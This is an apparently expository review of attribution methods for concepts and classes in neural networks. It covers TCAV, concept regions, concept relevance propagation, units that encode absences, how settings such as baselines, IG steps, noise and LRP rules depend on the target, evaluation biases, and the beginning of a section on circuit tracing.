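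Similar concepts produce similar directions, so they are hard to tell apart. Kim and colleagues therefore also train classifiers to separate one concept from its alternatives, such as stripes from dots and mesh. The resulting direction shows whether the class depends on stripes in particular or on texture in general.

Kim et al. (2018) checked TCAV on networks whose behaviour they could partly verify. They printed captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on these images, varying how often the captions were wrong. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions. Accuracy on cabs stayed high for every network, so the networks had recognised cabs mainly from the photograph. For cucumbers, accuracy depended on how unreliable the captions had been in training. The TCAV scores for "photograph" and "caption" followed the same pattern.

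Fifty people who looked at IG and SmoothGrad maps from these networks identified the more important of the two concepts 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. This is a poor result for heatmaps, but the comparison with TCAV is uneven because TCAV received the two concepts in advance and returned a number for each, while people had to judge by eye. Adding up the attributions inside and outside the caption separately would have made a closer comparison.

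TCAV can also help explain errors. A model that grades diabetic eye disease often graded mild cases as moderate. A type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe grade had a fairly high TCAV score for the mild grade.

### Measuring the concept itself

Finding what in the input raises a concept requires a single number that measures the concept, and the choice of measure affects the attributions. A projection $v \cdot h$ scales with the length of $h$, while cosine similarity depends only on its direction. With $h = (1, 1)$ and $v = (1, 0)$, the projection is 1, and gradient × activation gives (1, 0). The cosine similarity is 0.71, and gradient × activation gives (0.35, −0.35). The second activation gets a negative score because it turns $h$ away from $v$. For cosine similarity these scores always sum to zero, because scaling $h$ up or down doesn't change the similarity. The scores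 can therefore show what turns the activations towards a concept, but their total doesn't measure how strong the match is.

The attribution also depends on which positions the target includes. Suppose a channel has the values 5, −4, −3 and 0 at four positions before its ReLU. The maximum is 5 and the sum is −2, so the concept counts as strongly present if the target is the maximum, but absent if it is the sum. A sum suits a texture spread over the image, and a maximum suits a small object, although an attribution to the maximum ignores every other place where the concept appears.

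A single direction can't represent every concept. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, give the example of a network that separates tigers, zebras, lions and cows. If tigers and zebras sit at opposite corners of a square and lions and cows at the other two, a straight line can cut off any one class, but no line separates the striped animals from the plain ones. They replace the direction with a density, where $h_n^+$ and $h_n^-$ are activations on $N$ examples with the concept and $N$ without it:

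$$\rho(h) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \kappa(h, h_n^+) - \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \kappa(h, h_n^-)$$

The function $\kappa$ increases as two vectors get closer. A classifier based on the same idea divides the layer into a region where the concept is present and one where it is absent. The TCAR score of a class is the share of its images that fall in the concept's region.

On handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds, TCAR correlated at 1.00, 0.99 and 0.86 with the share of examples in each class that people had labelled with the concept. TCAV's correlations were 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that TCAR is more faithful, but the two scores measure different things. TCAR doesn't use the layers after $h$. If the output of those layers didn't depend on stripes, "zebra" would still get a TCAR score of 1 for stripes, while its TCAV score would be 0. The comparison favours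 TCAR because the labels record whether a concept is present, which is what TCAR measures. The better evidence for regions is that their classifiers identified the concepts more accurately on new examples.

The density is a single number, so it can serve as the target of an ordinary attribution. Crabbé and van der Schaar applied IG to it and compared the resulting input maps with IG maps for the class. The correlations were below 0.25 in absolute value on all three datasets. Maps for related concepts did agree, with a correlation of 0.71 between "loop" and "curvature" for digits, which suggests that noise alone doesn't explain the low correlations. Part of the difference between the concept and class maps may arise because the class target was a probability.

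### From the class through a concept to the pixels

The middle row of the first worked example, the class through the concept, is what concept relevance propagation (CRP) computes. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, start with LRP and add a mask. The score passes backward from the class to the chosen layer as usual. There the mask keeps the relevance of the chosen channels and sets the rest to zero, and the remainder continues down to the pixels:

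$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}} \, m_k R_k$$

Here $m_k$ is 1 if unit $k$ belongs to the chosen concept and 0 otherwise.

In the small network at $x = (2, 1)$, the concept receives a relevance of 2 from the class. The inputs contribute 2 and −1 to the concept, which total 1, so their relevances are $2 \times 2/1 = 4$ and $2 \times (-1)/1 = -2$. Masking the concept and keeping the direct route gives (0, 1). The two maps add up to (4, −1), the ordinary map for the class. With the basic rule, CRP splits a class map into one part per channel, and each part sums to that channel's relevance to the class. Masking in several layers can trace a concept to the simpler ones it depends on.

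The sign of a pixel in such a map depends on both the pixel's effect on the concept and the concept's effect on the class. If the concept counted against the class, with a weight of −2 instead of 2, the map would be (−4, 2), and $x_1$ would have negative relevance even though it excites the concept. Reading the map correctly therefore also requires knowing the sign of the concept's own relevance.

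Achtibat and colleagues found channels whose relevance changed sign between classes. Four channels in a VGG-16 classifier responded to buttons, and their activation maps looked partly alike on the same image. For the class "remote control", the two channels for round buttons had positive relevance, and the one for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. For "laptop computer", the signs were nearly reversed. The fourth channel mattered little for either class but a lot for "typewriter keyboard". An attribution with these channels as the target would show buttons in every case, but not how the network uses the channels to tell the classes apart.

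The same distinction affects how researchers identify what a channel represents. They usually look at the images that activate it most. Achtibat and colleagues instead select images where the channel has the highest relevance for a class. For a group of channels that responded to a watermark on pictures of safes, the images with the highest activation suggested white strokes, while those with the highest relevance suggested, more specifically, written characters.

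One of these channels was also relevant to whistles, mops and can openers, whose pictures carried similar watermarks, and to pumas and spiderwebs, where it responded to whiskers and threads. Removing it would therefore stop the network from using a shortcut for some classes but take away legitimate evidence for others. Achtibat and colleagues set the 20 most relevant watermark channels to zero one after another and found that the watermark helped the network recognise the safe but was not decisive.

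They also tested whether CRP helps people recognize what a network relies on. They trained one network to rely on a black border around images and another not to, then asked 25 people per method whether the border had influenced a prediction.

| Method | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89% | 73% |
| Grad-CAM | 75% | 53% |
| IG | 54% | 50% |

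Participants who saw IG maps did worst and reported the highest confidence. The CRP group also saw example images for each concept, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the conditional maps. The study does show that people who see one heatmap per prediction can miss something as conspicuous as a black border.

### Units that respond to something missing

The input $x_2$ in the small network has counterparts in real classifiers. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say that a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the unit's activation. Such a unit can combine a negative connection to the concept with a source of positive activation, such as another concept or a bias. The unit $c$ fits this description because it responds to $x_1$ when $x_2$ is absent.

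An ordinary attribution is likely to miss evidence that comes from a feature's absence. A network may recognise an Irish setter partly because the dog lacks the snout of a spaniel, but a photograph of a setter has no spaniel snout, so there are no pixels to receive the score. To solve this, Hesse and colleagues keep "Irish setter" as the target and compute the attribution on images of other classes, so that the snout in a photograph of a spaniel can get a negative score. They also look for image patches that minimise a unit's value before its activation function, because a ReLU would turn all the negative values into zero.

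They tested this on ImageNet classifiers by taking the 100 images that most activated each unit in the final backbone layer and pasting a 48 × 48 patch into a random corner of each. The table gives the average activation over all units.

| Classifier | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
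| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

The least activating patches lowered activation significantly more than random ones in all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 units in ViT-B/16. Hesse and colleagues conclude that most units encode absences. This is right under their definition, but the definition is broad and their test makes it easy to meet. They selected each patch because it gave the channel one of its lowest values, so pasting it in was likely to lower the channel's average. The counts show that nearly every channel has something that suppresses it, but not that this suppression often affects the predicted class.

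A second experiment gives better evidence that absences can affect predictions. Hesse and colleagues trained classifiers on photographs of skin lesions and added a colourful patch to every benign example. They tried to stop them from using the patch by penalising any attribution to it during training, either for the "benign" logit only or for both logits. The table gives average accuracy over benign and malignant images.

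| Penalty during training | Patches on benign images | Patches on malignant images | No patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| "Benign" logit | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Both logits | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

With a penalty on the "benign" logit alone, the network could still treat a missing patch as evidence of malignancy. The patch had a negative attribution for "malignant" on benign images, which a map for "benign" can't show. Penalising both logits raised accuracy without patches to 0.81, the same as for a network trained without the patches.

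Hesse and colleagues take this match as a sign that they had removed the bias. But the network still recognised only 43% of malignant lesions with a patch, against 88% without one, so much of the bias remained. Attributing the difference between the two logits would have shown both uses of the patch in one map, though it couldn't have separated them.

### Six concepts for one class

The methods so far start from a concept someone has named or a channel someone has picked. Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, instead use class attribution at a hidden layer to decide which activations to turn into concepts. The procedure for a class A is as follows.

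1. Collect up to 60 images that the network predicts as A, whether or not the prediction is correct.
2. Compute DeepLIFT attributions from A's logit to the chosen layer, averaged over 20 noisy copies as in SmoothGrad, with a white image as the baseline.
3. Average the attributions over channels to get one number per position. Set the activations to zero where this number is negative, and multiply them by it elsewhere.
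4. Factorise the weighted activations from all the images into six non-negative directions, which serve as the concepts.
5. For each direction, find the crop from the validation images whose activations have the highest cosine similarity to it.

The attribution in step 2 concerns the class, but the six directions describe activations. The method doesn't score the directions afterwards, so it doesn't estimate how much each one raises the class score. Researchers could estimate this with the concept-level deletion scores from Fel and colleagues.

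Herdt and Otero Baguer test the six concepts together by stacking the six crops into a single image and checking whether the network predicts A. Because crops from images of A might bias the result towards A, they repeat the test using only crops from images that the network assigns to other classes. For "basketball", these crops came from images the network classified as a balloon, a racket, a wooden spoon, a rugby ball and, twice, a volleyball. The network still labelled the stack "basketball". The table gives the share of the 1,000 ImageNet classes for which the test succeeded.

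| Model | Layer | Any crops | No crops from images predicted as A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Last convolutional layer (4.2) | 94.1% | 71.0% |
| ResNet50 | 3.5 | 56.3% | 30.0% |
| ResNet34 | Last convolutional layer (4.2) | 92.5% | 65.4% |
| ResNet34 | 3.5 | 34.3% | 20.0% |
| ResNet50, adversarially trained | Last convolutional layer (4.2) | 72.8% | 42.9% |
| ResNet50, adversarially trained | 3.5 | 22.0% | 14.0% |

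These rates are high, given that a random guess would be right once in a thousand. They show that the six crops together are often sufficient for the network to predict the class, but not that those concepts are necessary for classifying ordinary photographs. A column of six unrelated crops is also far from anything in the training data. Herdt and Otero Baguer acknowledge that the procedure can also be seen as generating adversarial examples, and the lower rates for the adversarially trained network are consistent with that interpretation.

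The advantage of the last layer is also hard to interpret, because some of it could come from larger crops. The crops measure 74 × 74 pixels for layer 4.2 and 32 × 32 for layer 3.5, so those for layer 4.2 contain more than five times as much of an image. Testing both layers with crops of the same size would show whether crop size matters. Herdt and Otero Baguer also suspect that the concepts from the last layer are harder to interpret.

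The test covers the whole pipeline, from attribution to the choice of crops. Herdt and Otero Baguer did not try another attribution method, so the 94.1% is not evidence that DeepLIFT with SmoothGrad is the best choice. At the last convolutional layer of a ResNet, the test could hardly show that DeepLIFT is better than IG, because IG with the same baseline would give the same scores there, apart from the added noise. A comparison at layer 3.5 would be more informative, especially if it included a version that skipped attribution and factorised the raw activations.

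The explanations can fail for classes that closely resemble others. For the adversarially trained ResNet50, the six crops for "Alaskan malamute" at layer 3.5 produced a probability of 0.37 for "Eskimo dog" and only 0.14 for the malamute. Herdt and Otero Baguer then looked for what supports a malamute over a Siberian husky, rather than what supports a malamute in general. They trained a linear classifier to separate the two classes' activations and weighted each position by how far it lay on the malamute side, instead of by its attribution. The new crops raised the malamute's probability to 0.50, but they included grass and the tops of human heads, which are not features of the dog.

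To check whether the network used people as evidence, they pasted a person into the corner of 60 images predicted as huskies. The average probability of "malamute" rose from 0.203 to 0.265, and that of "husky" fell from 0.377 to 0.265. Pasting a black shape instead lowered both slightly, so covering part of the image doesn't explain the change. However, the person was cut from an image that the network had classified as a malamute, and the cut-out may have included other evidence for that class. Repeating the test with people from unrelated photographs would rule that out.

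## How the settings depend on what is being explained

A concept and a class score are different functions of the same activations, so a setting that suits one may not suit the other. A concept measured as a projection, $v \cdot h$, is linear in the activations of its own layer. A unit or SAE feature usually has a threshold, because a ReLU keeps it at zero until its input turns positive. A class score is usually computed several nonlinear layers later. One can work out how most settings should change with the target from these differences, but the experiments mostly cover class scores explained at the input.

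### Baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the target is close to zero at the baseline, so that the attributions describe the input and not the baseline. Each new target needs its own check, because a black image that gives "zebra" almost no probability may still strongly activate a concept such as darkness. If that concept has strength 4 on the black image and 3 on a photograph taken at night, complete attributions sum to −1, even though the photograph is dark.

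Zero is not always the right reference for a concept's strength either. A linear classifier that detects a concept has a decision boundary, which might lie at a projection of 2. An image with a projection of 1 is then on the "absent" side, so the concept's amount is −1 when measured from the boundary, although it is +1 when measured from zero.

Papers that divide a logit among concepts use different baselines. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) measures each concept from a synthetic baseline at which the concept detectors are uncertain. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026), which attributes the difference between two logits, sets every concept to zero. Zero makes sense for amounts that can't be negative, such as those from non-negative matrix factorisation, but the decision boundary, where a detector is uncertain, makes more sense for a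 direction from a linear classifier.

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommended an all-zero embedding as the baseline, though they acknowledged that it isn't a valid input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues that ordinary next-word models were never trained to treat zeros or padding as missing information, whereas the paper's own model was trained on masked tokens. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) compared several baselines on text and found that all of them had similar comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores. Those scores are averages, so the attributions for a single text could still differ a lot between baselines.

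### Number of IG steps

If the target is linear in the source layer, the gradient is the same everywhere on the path and one step gives the exact answer. This is true of any projection explained at its own layer.

This changes when the concept has a threshold, as in $c = \text{ReLU}(h - 1)$. At $h = 1.1$, with a baseline of 0, the correct attribution is the concept's strength, 0.1. The gradient is 0 for the first 91% of the path and 1 after that. If we take the gradient at the end of each step, one step gives an attribution of 1.1, five steps give 0.22, 50 give 0.11 and 300 give 0.103. With $m$ steps, the error can be as large as $1.1/m$. That hardly matters for a strong concept, but it can exceed the whole attribution of a concept that is only just active.

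Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the attributions' sum within 5% of the correct total, and they advise checking this. When a concept is being explained, the correct total is the change in the concept score, not the class score. In the study of semantic markers in text, performance levelled off at about 300 steps.

*SCALAR* (2025) used only five steps, with a baseline of zero, to attribute SAE features to features in an earlier layer. Repeating the calculation on different samples of activations gave nearly identical scores. This suggests that the scores depend little on the sample, but an error from taking too few steps would recur in every repeat. Recomputing some of the scores with 50 steps would test for that error.

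A probability may also need more steps than a logit, because its gradient is concentrated on the part of the path where the prediction changes. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) tests attribution methods on text classifiers and runs IG in eight versions, one for each combination of target (probability or logit), baseline (zero or mask-type), and number of steps (100 or 1,000).

### SmoothGrad noise and samples

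A linear concept has the same gradient at every noisy copy, so SmoothGrad's noise changes nothing and one sample is enough.

Noise can switch on a concept that has a ReLU. Suppose the value entering the ReLU, the pre-activation, is −1, and the noise there has a standard deviation of 1. Without noise, the concept is off, so its plain gradient is zero. With noise, the concept is on in about 16% of samples, those where the noise exceeds 1. SmoothGrad therefore gives each source value about 16% of the gradient it would have if the concept were on.

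| Noise at the pre-activation (standard deviation) | Share of samples active, pre-activation −1 | Share of samples active, pre-activation +1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 98% |
| 1 | 16% | 84% |
| 2 | 31% | 69% |
| 5 | 42% | 58% |

With enough noise, the map hardly depends on whether the concept is present. What matters is the noise at the pre-activation, which is larger when more source values feed into it. If each source value gets independent noise $\sigma$ and the pre-activation has weights $w$, its noise is $\sigma \lVert w \rVert$. With 100 inputs of weight 0.1 that equals $\sigma$, and with 10,000 such inputs it is $10\sigma$. The usual advice of 10–20% of the pixel range came from looking at class maps, and for concepts the same percentage can produce very different amounts of pre-activation noise. A class logit has no ReLU of its own, so noise can't switch its whole map on or off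 in this way.

The effect is sometimes useful. In the earlier network with $c = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, the gradient and IG both gave (0, 0) at $x = (1, 2)$ and did not show that $x_2$ was keeping the concept off. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.71 to each input gives the pre-activation a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, and SmoothGrad returns (0.16, −0.16). These values correctly describe what would turn the concept on, but a reader who isn't told that $c = 0$ could mistake them for an explanation of a concept that is present.

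The number of samples controls how precise the average is. With 50 samples, the 16% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. With noise of 0.5, only 2.3% of samples are active, and nearly a third of runs with 50 samples contain no active samples. Two runs that differ only in their random seed can therefore give different results, with a blank map from one and a detailed map from the other.

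In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) measured such effects for class probabilities, using 1,735 ImageNet images and four classifiers. SmoothGrad maps with 50 to 800 samples looked stable, but individual pixels still changed. In one example, the structural similarity between a ResNet's map and the gradient of an adversarially trained ResNet was 0.52 without smoothing, 0.67 with 50 samples and 0.74 with 800. Bansal and colleagues warn that smoothing can make two different networks look alike. However, adding samples at a fixed noise level reduces sampling error without changing what SmoothGrad estimates, and removing noise from a map is likely to raise structural similarity anyway.

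### LRP rule

LRP starts from the value of the target, so the same constant $\varepsilon$ in the denominator can be negligible for a class and large for a concept. Suppose two activations contribute 5 and −4.9 to a concept, for a strength of 0.1. The basic rule gives them relevances of 5 and −4.9, but with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ they get 0.83 and −0.82, about a sixth as much. If contributions of 25 and −5 produce a class logit of 20, the same $\varepsilon$ gives 24.4 and −4.9. A value of $\varepsilon$ tuned on logits can therefore remove most of the relevance from the map for a weak concept.

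In transformers, the rule for attention matters too. The AH-rule, like RelP, holds the attention weights fixed, so it misses effects on where a head attends. AttnLRP, by contrast, passes relevance back through the calculation that produces the weights.

*Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Rezaei Jafari, Lazard et al., 2026) chose between these rules by experiment. Its models read the gene activity of a single cell. Cell2Sentence (C2S) feeds a language model the names of the cell's most active genes, and scGPT encodes each gene's name and activity. The targets were the logits of linear probes on the final layer, so each target corresponded to a direction in a hidden layer, like a concept vector.

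A method's score was the area under the output curve when perturbing genes from least to most relevant, minus the area when perturbing them in the reverse order. Larger scores are better.

| Network | AttnLRP | AH-rule | IG | Gradient × input | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2S built on Pythia-410M | 1.283 | 1.198 | 1.160 | −0.600 | 0.013 |
| C2S built on Gemma2-2B | 0.945 | 1.085 | 0.068 | −0.121 | 0.005 |
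| scGPT trained on blood cells | 5.140 | 4.948 | −1.576 | 0.268 | −0.008 |

The better LRP rule depends on the network, even though the task is the same. When the target was instead the predicted effect of altering a gene, swapping AttnLRP for the AH-rule in the prediction module barely changed the rankings. The rank correlations were 0.999 and 0.946 for two ways of aggregating relevance across cells. The model also changed, so this doesn't show that the target made the difference.

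### Size of the occluded patch

For a linear target, occluding a patch $p$ lowers the target by exactly the sum of its parts:

$$F(u) - F(u_{\setminus p}) = \sum_{i \in p} w_i (u_i - u'_i)$$

A large patch then scores the same as the small patches inside it combined, so size affects only the resolution.

With a nonlinear target, a patch can be too small to change the output noticeably. Bansal and colleagues placed a tennis ball on a black 224 × 224 image. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels gave blank maps, because the classifier still recognised the partly covered ball. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the maps made with large patches highlighted an area bigger than the ball.

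When the target is a concept, the patch should match the size of the concept, not the object. A patch big enough to hide a zebra is too coarse to locate its stripes. The right patch size also depends on how the target combines positions. Suppose a concept has strength 5 in two places. If the target is the maximum, covering either place alone leaves it at 5, so both places score 0, and only a patch that covers both has an effect. If the target is the sum, each place scores 5, and a small patch is enough.

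### Source layer and position

A class score can be attributed to any layer, but a concept can be attributed only to its own layer or an earlier one, since later activations don't affect it. Advice such as "use the last convolutional layer" therefore doesn't apply to a concept found halfway through the network. The distance between the source layer and the target is a better guide to the settings than the source layer's depth. At zero distance, a concept measured by projection is a linear function of the source activations, so most settings stop mattering, but the attribution also explains very little.

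*A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* splits attribution into two parts, from SAE features to a hidden layer and from that layer to the input tokens, and describes a plan to apply the same six methods to both. The two parts are different functions, so a baseline or step count that works for one needs to be checked on the other.

The best tokens to read a concept from can also change with depth. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues trained probes at four depths. In early and middle layers, the cell type was generally easier to read from an average over all tokens than from a single summary token. Towards the last layers, the information became concentrated in the summary token. These results concern probe accuracy rather than attributions, but they matter when choosing which score to explain. In an early layer, an attribution for the last token's concept score may explain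 a quantity that barely measures the concept.

*FaCT* (2025) comes closest to comparing the two kinds of target with everything else held constant. It traces a concept back to the pixels from either the concept's activation or its contribution to a class logit. The first method adds up all positions equally, and the second weights each position by its effect on the logit. The two maps looked the same. They have to be the same up to a constant if the layers after the concept weight every position equally, so the result may not hold for other networks. *FaCT* compared the maps visually and didn't tune any setting separately for each target.

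### Channels and signs

If the target is the projection onto a concept vector $v$, summed over positions, and the source is the same layer, then gradient × activation summed over channels equals $v \cdot h$ at each position. The attribution map is then the same as the concept's activation map.

Taking absolute values before summing can make an absent concept look present. With $v = (1, -1)$ and $h = (3, 3)$, the channel scores are 3 and −3. They sum to 0, matching the projection, but their absolute values sum to 6. This is a practical problem because concept directions from linear classifiers usually have both positive and negative weights.

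*Visual-TCAV* (2024) applies IG to a hidden layer for a class logit, deliberately discards the negative attributions, weights each channel by its association with a concept, and sums over positions. The result estimates the concept-related evidence for the class. It differs from the concept's net contribution because two channels with attributions of 5 and −4 count as 5 instead of 1.

Averaging over images raises the same question. If a concept adds 2 to a logit difference on half the images and subtracts 2 on the rest, its signed average is 0 and its absolute average is 2. *Contrastive Concept Importance* defines both averages, while *SCALAR* uses the root mean square, which also gives 2. The signed average shows which class a concept favours overall, while the absolute average and root mean square show whether it matters at all.

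For class targets, the signs of attribution scores have distorted evaluation. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) examines a test that removes the highest-scoring pixels from every training image, retrains the network and measures how much accuracy falls. With 90% of pixels removed, the gradient, SmoothGrad and IG all appeared worse than random removal. Strongly negative pixels remain in the images and often show part of the object, so the retrained network learns to use them. When Cai and colleagues kept the highest-scoring pixels instead, IG ranked first on all three datasets.

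They also prove that a feature can raise a class's logit but lower its probability. If two classes both have a logit of 0 and a feature adds 1 to the first and 3 to the second, the first class's probability falls from 0.50 to 0.12. A projection isn't normalized against other outputs, so its signs can't reverse in this way.

### Settings by target

The table marks each entry by what it rests on.

| Setting | Class target | Concept target |
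|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Several baselines gave similar average scores on text (experiment) | Choose one where the concept is off (derivation) |
| IG steps | Scores level off near 300 on text (experiment) | One if linear, many if just above a threshold (derivation) |
| SmoothGrad noise | 10–20% of the pixel range looked best (experiment) | No effect if linear; otherwise keep it small compared with the distance to the threshold (derivation) |
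| SmoothGrad samples | Pixels still change beyond 50 (experiment) | One if linear, more if few samples are active (derivation) |
| LRP rule | Higher γ localises better (experiment) | The best attention rule varied by network for probe logits (experiment); scale ε to the concept's strength (derivation) |
| Occlusion size | Patches much smaller than the object can give blank maps (experiment) | Affects only resolution if linear; otherwise fit the concept (derivation) |
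| Source layer | Early layers did best on deletion, deeper ones on insertion (experiment) | The concept's own layer or an earlier one (derivation) |
| Summing over channels | A plain sum preserves the total (derivation) | The same, and absolute values can show an absent concept (derivation) |
| Sign | Ignoring negative scores reversed a retraining test (experiment) | Negative means the value lowers the concept (derivation) |

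The evidence for the concept column is almost entirely algebraic. Bansal et al. and Cai et al. used only class targets, and Rezaei Jafari et al. didn't run the same network and settings on both kinds of target. An experiment that did so would take little compute. It could use one classifier and one set of concepts, and search the same grid of settings once for each target.

### Tuning for localisation or for faithfulness

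Even with a single class target, the best settings depend on the score. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes LRP as a game in which two players route relevance back through the network, and derives a family of rules with extra settings, including a temperature τ that controls how widely relevance spreads. Setting τ = 1 gives a standard LRP rule, and lower values concentrate relevance on the strongest paths.

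The study searched 2,021 configurations across all its methods on 50 validation images. For each method, it picked the configuration with the best combined rank on three localisation scores and, separately, the one with the best combined rank on three faithfulness scores. It then ran each chosen configuration once on 565 test images. The table gives results for an image transformer. All rows except the default use the settings chosen for localisation.

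| Method | Attribution on the object (higher is better) | Pixel flipping, first 20% (lower is better) | Largest change under small input changes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 | 0.456 |
| LRP with the γ-rule | 0.644 | 6.64 | 0.300 |
| Routing game, default (τ = 1) | 0.509 | 6.97 | 0.166 |
| Routing game, tuned | 0.711 | 7.48 | 0.729 |

Tuning the routing game for localisation made it the best method on that score but worse on the other two. With settings chosen for faithfulness, its pixel-flipping score improved to 6.78, but both LRP methods still did better. Around the tuned setting, raising τ from 0.3 to 1 lowered localisation from 0.723 to 0.461, and the maps began to include surroundings that the network had used.

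Object masks are an especially poor guide for tuning concept maps. If the concept is "water" and the object is a boat, a setting that keeps attribution on the boat hides the evidence for water. A localisation score for concepts would need a mask of the concept, and even then the network might detect water by the shape of the shore, which lies outside that mask.

Cai and colleagues found that the network matters as much as the score. They kept or removed the top-ranked pixels, fine-tuned the classification head on the resulting images, and measured the area between the two accuracy curves.

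| Method | ResNet50 | Swin transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Gradient × input | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| IG | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| IG with noise added along the path | 30.07 | 30.05 |

IG nearly fails on the transformer, but adding noise restores its performance. Cai and colleagues suggest two causes for the failure: a long flat stretch on the path and effects that cancel. They illustrate cancellation with $(x_1 - x_2)^2$, where IG from (0, 0) to (1, 1) assigns zero to both inputs. But symmetric noise doesn't help in this example, because the signed gradients still average to zero. The improvement on the transformer seems more likely to come from less noisy gradients or from a path that avoids the flat stretch.

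### Tuning on the score used for the test

Choosing settings by the same score that later ranks the methods biases the comparison in two ways. First, a method with more settings has more chances to score well by luck. Suppose every setting of two methods has a true score of 0.70, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.02. If one method has a single setting and the other has 20 with independent errors, the first scores 0.70 on average, while the best result from the second averages about 0.74. Scoring the chosen setting on held-out images removes this advantage, because its score there averages 0.70.

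The other bias persists on new images, because the settings can exploit quirks of the score. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) takes this to the extreme by training a second network directly on the insertion score. This network ranks the pixels, and training keeps a random number of the top ones and rewards rankings that preserve the original output. That output can be a hidden-layer vector instead of class scores, so the method could also work for concept targets. Because the network is trained on the insertion score, a high score shows that the training worked. The paper therefore also reports stability, the size of the smallest set of pixels to delete, and a weight-randomisation test.

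A second score is useful only if the first does not determine it. Møller and colleagues define insertion as adding the most important pixels first and deletion as removing the least important first. If both use the same replacement for missing pixels, they test the same images, and the areas under the two curves always sum to 1. The usual deletion score removes the most important pixels first, so it is a more independent check. A shared baseline can still favour some methods, as in the deletion test by Herdt and colleagues.

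*Playing the Network Backward* uses both safeguards and adds a harder test. On a new dataset, it kept the routing game's old settings but searched for new ones for every rival method, and the routing game still led on localisation, 0.459 to 0.413. Even with held-out data, though, the search favours methods with more settings to adjust, because they have more chances to find a good combination.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues chose their LRP rules by the perturbation test and then judged the attributions by a different standard, whether they ranked known marker genes highly. In their simulated data, they developed the analysis on one cellular context and looked at the other only after settling the procedure. They also show that a second score needs a demanding control. When they knew only a few of the true gene connections, their attributions recovered those connections better than two random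 controls, but not significantly better than rewired networks in which each gene kept the same number of connections.

Average scores can hide instability too. Bansal and colleagues found that changing LIME's random seed often changed individual maps, but the average insertion score varied 130 times as much when they changed the number of image regions as when they changed the seed. Someone tuning LIME on the average score would conclude that the seed doesn't matter, although it may change the map a doctor sees for one patient.

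### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for attribution studies. Three define the question:

- the model and the exact number being explained
- what counts as a feature, and whether the display groups, clips or takes absolute values of the scores
- the baseline

Four define the method:

- how it represents absence
- its path or sampling scheme
- the axioms it satisfies
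- its number of steps or samples, with random seeds and an estimate of the error

The last three concern evidence:

- a randomisation test
- at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability
- the known failures that could apply

They also give a procedure for when two methods disagree. Researchers should first match the output, features, baselines and definitions of absence, then rerun each method with a larger budget to estimate its error. Only a disagreement that remains after that is a real difference between the methods.

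The checklist covers attribution to inputs, so a study of hidden layers should also report the source layer, the positions included in the target, and how the researchers found the concept, with the seed if it came from an SAE. None of the ten items covers how the researchers chose their settings, so a reader also needs to know how many configurations they tried for each method, which images they tried them on, and which score they used to choose among them.

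## Attributing one learned feature to earlier ones

The source and the target of an attribution can both be learned features. For example, when a language model completes an acronym, attribution can estimate how much an early feature for the word "Digital" increases the activation of a later feature that promotes the letter D. Doing this for every pair of active features gives an attribution graph, where each node is a feature and each edge shows how much one feature contributes to another.

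An SAE rewrites the activations at a single point, so SAE features in different layers are connected through the model's own nonlinear computation. This makes attribution between them difficult, because a gradient describes that computation only locally. Circuit tracing avoids this problem by replacing some of the nonlinear parts with sparse features too. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) and applied it to an 18-layer language model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

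### Building an attribution graph

The method starts by replacing the model's MLP blocks with a transcoder, a sparse network that learns to predict an MLP block's output from its input. In the cross-layer version that Ameisen and colleagues use, each feature reads the residual stream $x^\ell$ at one layer and adds to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'}$$

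Here $a^\ell$ holds the feature activations and $\hat{y}^\ell$ the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. When the largest transcoder replaced every MLP block, the 18-layer model's most likely next token stayed the same in 50% of cases. Ameisen and colleagues counted only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement is probably higher on easier text.

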